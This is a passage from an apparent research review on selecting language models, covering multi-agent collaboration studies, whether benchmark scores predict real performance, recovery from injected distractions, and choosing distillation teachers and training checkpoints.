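Training with the group reward gave the best group score in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and the group score never fell below the untrained model's. The evidence for individual combinations is often weak, since the whole 95% interval lies above the untrained model's score in only 11 of the 24. The averages are clearer, since they improve for all three methods.

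Training Qwen to solve problems alone usually helped the group too. GRPO with a solo reward improved the group's score in 19 of the 24 combinations, and DAPO did so in 21. Training with the group reward raised Qwen's solo score by about as much as solo training did, or more. The rank correlation between the six versions' solo and group averages, calculated for this report, is 0.53 for LLM-Blender, 0.79 for debate and −0.09 for SLM-MUX. Six versions are too few for precise values, but these results do not suggest that solo ability and usefulness to a group are unrelated.

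A higher solo score did not always make Qwen more useful to the group. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test, DAPO raised Qwen's solo score by 6.2 points but lowered the group's score with SLM-MUX by 3.6. Training Qwen to imitate successful group work brought one of the larger solo gains but made it the weakest collaborator among the trained versions. On a set of olympiad problems not used in training, the two versions trained with a solo reward lowered the group's score by 20 and 25 points, while the version trained with the group reward raised it by 7.5. That set has only 40 problems, so the rise amounts to three more correct answers.

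A single member can harm a group. On one chemistry question, all three partners proposed the correct option and the untrained Qwen proposed a wrong one, yet the merged answer was Qwen's. On about 5% of all test questions, the untrained Qwen answered correctly on its own but the group was wrong. After Qwen was trained with the group reward, this share was about 4%.

### Two copies with half a map each

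In these groups, every model sees the whole question. Cooperation is harder when each model has only part of the information. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with different cells hidden, so they had to combine their copies to see the whole maze. They had to exchange messages and agree on each move. In most tests, both agents were copies of the same model.

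For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with a complete map and once with both partial maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two partial maps. Almost all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The table shows some results for these pairs. Progress is the share of the shortest route that the pair covered.

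| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

Larger models and reasoning models generally did better, but Grok 3 mini did far better than Grok 3. The solo scores with a complete map could not have predicted all of these differences, because so many models scored close to the maximum. Harder mazes might have produced a wider range of solo scores.

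Distilled models lost the most performance when collaborating. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, fell far behind the larger models they came from. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models may lose some of their ability to collaborate when they are distilled. But most of the distilled models are also small, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of distillation and size. Grok 3 mini, which is reportedly small but not distilled, is some evidence that size is not the whole explanation.

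Many failures began with a misunderstanding about notation. In one dialogue, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other copy read them as column and row. Stronger models tended to prevent this in their opening message. o3 defined a coordinate system, described its part of the map and asked for the rest, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant.

When the two models were different, the result also depended on which one wrote first. A pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In another test, o3 wrote only the first message before a second copy of the weak model replaced it, and this alone improved the result substantially. When two weak models began and o3 replaced one of them, the switch helped less the longer the weak models had already talked.

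This is a kind of guidance that does not leak the answer, since o3 had seen only half of the map when it wrote its message and could not have revealed the route. The weak models could evidently use a stronger model's start when that start established how to communicate. By contrast, the models in Li and Goyal's guidability test rarely succeeded with a stronger model's start on problems far beyond their ability.

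Some of the scores reflect the grading program as well as the models. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the program could not handle. They averaged 0.48 together, but Sonnet averaged about 0.73 with three other models. A model's score with a copy of itself therefore does not reliably predict its value to other partners.

### How much of the loss comes from coordination

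A pair of models could fail because neither can combine two partial views of a puzzle, or because they communicate badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by testing eleven models on 32 puzzles. It compared one model with the full information, one model with both partial views, and two copies of a model with one view each. Scores are averages in per cent.

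| Type of puzzle | One model, full information | One model, both views | Two copies, one view each | Share of the loss due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 74.8 | 69.9 | 42.6 | 85% |
| Relations and networks | 89.7 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 86% |
| Scheduling and logic | 86.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 | 80% |

On the map puzzles, scores fall by 32.2 points in total. Splitting the information into two views lowers a single model's score by 4.9 points, and dividing the work between two copies lowers the score by another 27.3 points, or 85% of the total drop. The models can thus combine the views quite well when they have both. The 27.3-point drop includes the effects of everything that changes when a second agent joins, such as unclear messages, missing questions and an early end to the dialogue.

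Sun and colleagues found that failed pairs often invented facts, did not ask for missing information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions against these habits recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 points. Since the instructions did not change the models, at least part of the loss is not a fixed limit on their ability.

The paper reports that the loss from working in pairs falls steadily as models become more capable. Its chart sorts the models by this loss, which makes the pattern look more regular than an independent ranking might. Even so, the weakest models lose about half of their solo score in pairs, while GPT-5 falls only from 99.4% to 93.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 94.5% to 86.9%. On these puzzles, a solo score gives some indication of how well a model will work with a copy of itself.

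The solo score is less useful for choosing a strong partner for a weak model. Sun and colleagues combined three strong models with GPT-4.1 nano, which scores 35.2% when paired with a copy of itself.

| Strong model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4.1 nano, strong model first | With GPT-4.1 nano, nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
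| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.2 | 72.8 | 71.8 |

All three strong models roughly doubled the weak model's score. The 13-point gap between the solo scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro almost disappeared when each was paired with the weak model, with averages of 73.1% and 72.3% over the two orders. The weak partner seems to limit the pair's score. GPT-5 did better when it wrote second, so the advantage of starting with the stronger model, seen in the mazes, does not hold for every task. Both studies tested only pairs of models on artificial puzzles, and larger groups may behave differently.

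### Finishing another model's dialogue

In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one model gathers the information and another draws the conclusion. In their film task, a model asks a simulated user ten questions of the form "Would you prefer this film to that one?" and then recommends a film from a new list. The score depends on how highly the user would rank that film.

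The score was 75.2% when Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the questions and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash made the recommendation, and 75.7% when they swapped roles. The paper reports these results as 11% below the stronger model's own score and 13% above the weaker model's, which implies that the models scored about 84% and 67% when each did the whole task.

Good questions helped nearly as much as good recommendations in Badola and colleagues' film task, although they emphasize the final step. Starting from Flash alone, replacing only the model that asks questions with Pro raised the score by about 8 points, and replacing only the model that recommends raised it by about 9. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment with exchanged reasoning traces, by contrast, the result depended almost entirely on the model that finished. All of those traces came from correct solutions to problems that the finishing model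 had the information to solve alone, whereas the second model in the film task can use only what the first one found out. The comparison covers only one task and two models from the same family, and Pro's questions may have been easier for Flash to use than questions from another developer's model.

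## Choosing a model when robustness or guidance matters

Anyone who picks a model by its benchmark score assumes that the score has predictive validity, meaning that it predicts how well the model will do in use. Researchers test this by comparing scores on one set of tasks with results on another. Scores predict results fairly well across a wide range of models, but much less well among models with similar scores. A perturbation test is therefore most useful for choosing among a few leading candidates.

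### When scores predict other results

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks. They compared the scores with results on eight tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, that should need the same everyday knowledge. A model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a benchmark by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the order were random. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared one model or none.

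Even where commonsense scores predicted performance on a task, they might only have reflected general ability. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans first predicted performance on each task from model size and three unrelated tests of grammar, mathematics and science, then added the commonsense scores. They fitted each prediction on five model families and applied it to the sixth. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one.

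The commonsense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for a task about physically implausible stories. R² stayed negative for sarcasm and speakers' emotions. Some of these failures may be due to small tests, since the emotion task has only 31 questions.

Improved versions of the benchmarks did not predict performance on the tasks better, so a reworded benchmark isn't necessarily a better guide to performance in use. For example, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but a paraphrased version had only 0.35.

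Two larger studies are more favourable to benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. For the 96 model settings with all twelve scores, the average score on eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on the twelfth, a work benchmark. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 163 tasks. From each model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of just under 7 percentage points.

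These predictions work partly because the models differ so much. In Zhu's data, release date alone explains about half of the variation in the models' general ability. Almost any two benchmarks will agree when old models are compared with new ones, but a buyer usually chooses among models of about the same age, so Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window. An average error of 7 points is also too large to separate models with similar scores, such as the five best mathematics models in Li and Goyal's comparison, which are only 3.5 points apart. None of these three studies tested how models respond to being disturbed in the middle of their work, so they can't show whether scores predict recovery.

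### How often disturbances must occur to change the choice

A simple calculation combines the benchmark score with recoverability. Let B be the benchmark score, R the recoverability and p the share of runs in which something disturbs the model. The expected success rate is

B(1 − p) + BpR = B(1 − p + pR)

The first term covers the undisturbed runs, and the second covers the disturbed ones. The table shows the formula's results for six of the fifteen models, calculated from their mathematics scores and their recoverability on the shared subset.

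| Model | Recoverability | No runs disturbed | 10% disturbed | 50% disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 33.4 | 82.6 | 77.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.8 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 81.0 | 78.7 | 69.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.4 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.4 |

If 10% of runs are disturbed, AM-Thinking-32B falls from first to fifth, but it is still far ahead of Qwen3-1.7B. Setting the expected success rates of two models equal gives the share at which the second overtakes the first:

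p* = (B₁ − B₂) / (B₁(1 − R₁) − B₂(1 − R₂))

Qwen3-30B-A3B overtakes AM-Thinking-32B once about 3% of runs are disturbed (1.5 / (55.0 − 9.9)). Qwen3-1.7B overtakes AM-Thinking-32B only when about 42% of runs are disturbed, and it never overtakes Qwen3-30B-A3B. Benchmark scores are therefore still useful for choosing between models whose scores are far apart, but they help little when the scores are close.

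Even the 3% may be too high. AM-Thinking's 1.5-point lead comes almost entirely from the two years of AIME, where it solved about two more of the 60 questions than Qwen3-30B-A3B. A lead that small could be due to chance. If it is, there is no reason to prefer AM-Thinking even without disturbances.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Recoverability is the same for every problem the model can solve. The shared subset contains only easy problems. With the individual subsets, which include many hard ones, recoverability is 25.3% for AM-Thinking-32B and 60.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the threshold rises to about 5%.
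- The disturbance in use is as harmful as the one in the test. If the two models instead recovered 80% and 90% of the time from an ordinary tool error, the threshold would be about 18%.
- A disturbance never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and it is equally likely on easy and hard problems.
- All wrong answers are equally costly, and so are all models to run.

A developer can estimate p from earlier runs, and p may be higher than expected for agents that take many steps. If each tool call has a 1% chance of returning something misleading, a run with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one disturbance (1 − 0.99²⁰). Such a run may also contain several disturbances, which the formula does not cover.

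### When the model will receive help

A similar formula estimates success with guidance. If a share g of runs includes help from a stronger model, and that help lets the weaker model solve a share G of the problems it would otherwise fail, expected success is roughly B + g(1 − B)G. This assumes that help doesn't make the weaker model fail problems it can already solve, which was nearly true in Li and Goyal's tests.

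R1-Llama-8B has the highest guidability on the individual subsets, 35.0%, compared with 22.5% for R1-Qwen-32B. But R1-Qwen-32B has a much higher benchmark score and would still score higher if every run included help, at 78.5% against 70.2%. Guidability only matters for the problems a model fails, so it rarely makes up for a large difference in benchmark score.

When two models have similar benchmark scores, guidability can decide the choice. DeepMath-1.5B scores 54.8% and has a guidability of 27.1%. R1-Llama-8B scores slightly lower, at 54.1%, but overtakes it once about 18% of runs include help. These figures are rough because they include cases where the guide had already given the answer, and the individual subsets leave out problems that a model solves only some of the time.

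### Testing the candidates

A developer with access to the candidate models can get better recovery figures than the published ones. Each step below prevents a particular mistake.

1. Make a shortlist by benchmark score. Under the assumptions above, a model that scores less than (1 − p) times the leader's score can't overtake the leader, even if it always recovers and the leader never does. With p at 10% and a leader at 82.6%, the cut-off is 74.3%, which leaves five of the fifteen models. This avoids both testing hopeless candidates and discarding a robust model that is one point behind.

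2. Use the disturbance that the model will meet. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, test agents with three kinds: tool failures, harmless changes in the environment (such as reordered data fields) and reworded instructions. For each, they divide accuracy with the disturbance by accuracy without it. A test with the wrong disturbance may miss the relevant weakness. EXAONE-Deep-32B, for example, handled repeated wrong steps almost perfectly but often failed after one irrelevant sentence.

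3. Test on two sets of problems, one that is the same for all candidates and one that each candidate can solve. Without the common set, a strong model may look fragile only because its problems are harder. Without the individual sets, the test leaves out the difficult problems.

4. Run the same problems again without a disturbance. Otherwise the developer would blame the disturbance for failures that are only bad luck.

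5. Vary the position and length of the disturbance. QwQ-32B scores 1.4 points higher than Qwen3-8B on the benchmarks. With the distraction at the very start, QwQ recovers 53.0% of the time and Qwen3-8B 71.0%, so Qwen3-8B is the better choice once about 9% of runs are disturbed. At the 80% cut, they recover about equally often (91.0% and 89.5%), and QwQ keeps its lead. Length also affects models differently. Doubling the distraction lowered DeepMath-1.5B's recovery by about 13 points and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged. A test at one position and length could easily favour the wrong model.

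6. For guidance, add an unguided baseline and an answer-forcing check, and discard guide traces that end in a wrong answer. Otherwise the developer might credit the guidance with problems that the model would have solved anyway or answers that it only copied, or penalise a model for rejecting bad advice.

7. Use enough problems. With 200 problems and a recovery rate of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate problems, it is about 4.3 points, so a gap of five points could well be chance. It would take about 600 problems per model to make that gap twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same problems usually reduces the number, because differences in difficulty then affect both.

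If the model will work in a group, the developer also has to test the whole group, because a model's contribution depends on the other members and on the software that combines them.

### Choosing a teacher for distillation

Benchmark scores are a poor basis for choosing a larger model to generate reasoning traces for training a smaller one, even if only the smaller model's benchmark score matters. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five student models on traces from each of eleven teachers. The teachers' mathematics scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with their students' scores. QwQ-32B ranked sixth by its own score but was the best or joint best teacher for two of the five students. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters reached 40.7% with traces from GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.3%, and 52.0%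 with traces from Qwen3-8B, which scored only 82.5%.

Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a measure of how well a teacher's traces suit a particular student. For each token in a trace, they record its rank among the tokens the student might have written next, and its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it. The measure is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

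and a low value is better. If the student considers a token 90% likely and ranks it first, the token's own ratio is 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and there is little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.1% and a rank of 50 has a ratio of about 7.2 and is too foreign. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of only 0.9. It is new to the student but close to something it might have written.

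This measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. In a test with six candidate teachers and 200 traces from each, students of the two teachers it ranked highest scored 48.3% on average. Students of the two largest teachers averaged 45.7%, and students of the two teachers that were actually best averaged 48.7%.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (*In Good GRACEs*, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, based on how the teacher's text would change the student's parameters. When they used it to choose among 15 teachers, the student's result on primary-school mathematics was up to 7.4% better than with the best-scoring teacher.

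There is little evidence outside mathematics. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) found a correlation of −0.07 between nine teachers' scores and their students' scores. With only nine teachers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.62, so it rules out very little. The students also learned from 2,400 labelled examples, which may have made the teacher less important.

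None of these studies tested whether the students recover from disturbances. Students can inherit poor recovery from traces that are entirely correct, so filtering out wrong answers does not prevent this. A developer could choose a few teachers whose traces suit the student, run the recovery test on those teachers, and then train a small trial student on each teacher's traces. A trial that is too short could miss a difference between students. In Li and Goyal's experiment, the difference between the smaller students became significant only from training step 300.

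### Choosing a checkpoint during training

Developers often train a model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so they have to choose which checkpoint from the first stage to continue training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that the best-scoring checkpoint often didn't lead to the best final model. For two base models, the rank correlation between the score after imitation and the final score was between 0.69 and 0.78. Some checkpoints scored higher because they had been trained on the same examples more times, and then gained less from reinforcement learning.

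Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct, was a better predictor. Its rank correlation with the final score was between 0.92 and 0.98. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the problem adds little to the ordinary score, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 96%. Reinforcement learning can build on these rare successes, but it has nothing to reward if every attempt fails.

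Kang and colleagues measured final mathematics scores, so pass@64 may not predict recovery. Reinforcement learning removed most of the inherited weakness in Li and Goyal's student models, so rejecting an early checkpoint for poor recovery could be a mistake if reinforcement learning is still to come. It makes more sense to test recovery after the last stage of training, on several checkpoints with similar scores, especially if the training set was small.

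When a developer tests many checkpoints and picks the best, its score also tends to overstate its true recovery rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true recovery rate of 75%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 200 problems. On average, the best score will be nearly 80%, purely by chance. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new problems gives a fair estimate.

### The case for choosing by score

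Benchmark scores are more practical to use than recovery tests because they are often already public, and independent testers measure many models under the same conditions. A recovery test of five candidates on 200 problems, with the disturbance at five positions, needs 5,000 new answers, not counting controls. Krumdick and colleagues reached their 7-point error with about 22,000 tokens per model when they chose questions that took few tokens to answer. One long reasoning trace can use more than that. However, their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose answers use more tokens.

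Recovery tests are also less settled. In Li and Goyal's results, the correlation between benchmark score and recovery ranged from −0.67 to 0.13 depending on details of the test. A developer who relied on one version of the test could reject a good model because of an arbitrary design choice. Developers usually can't run these tests on closed models, because they can't inject text into the reasoning trace.

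In some tests, models' rankings stay largely the same when their inputs are perturbed. When testers added noise to users' messages or tool results, the rank correlations between clean and noisy scores were 0.89 to 0.96. A developer whose agents face that kind of noise can reasonably start with the leaderboard, and may need no further test if one model is well ahead.

A recovery test is more worthwhile when several candidates have nearly the same score or when disturbances are frequent. Running the test is then a small burden compared with deploying a model like AM-Thinking-32B, which has the highest mathematics score of the fifteen models but lost two thirds of its correct answers after a distraction.

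Average success is also a poor basis for choosing a model when some failures are much worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. If an agent can delete files or spend money, its developer should also examine what it does after a disturbance, including in runs that end with the right answer.
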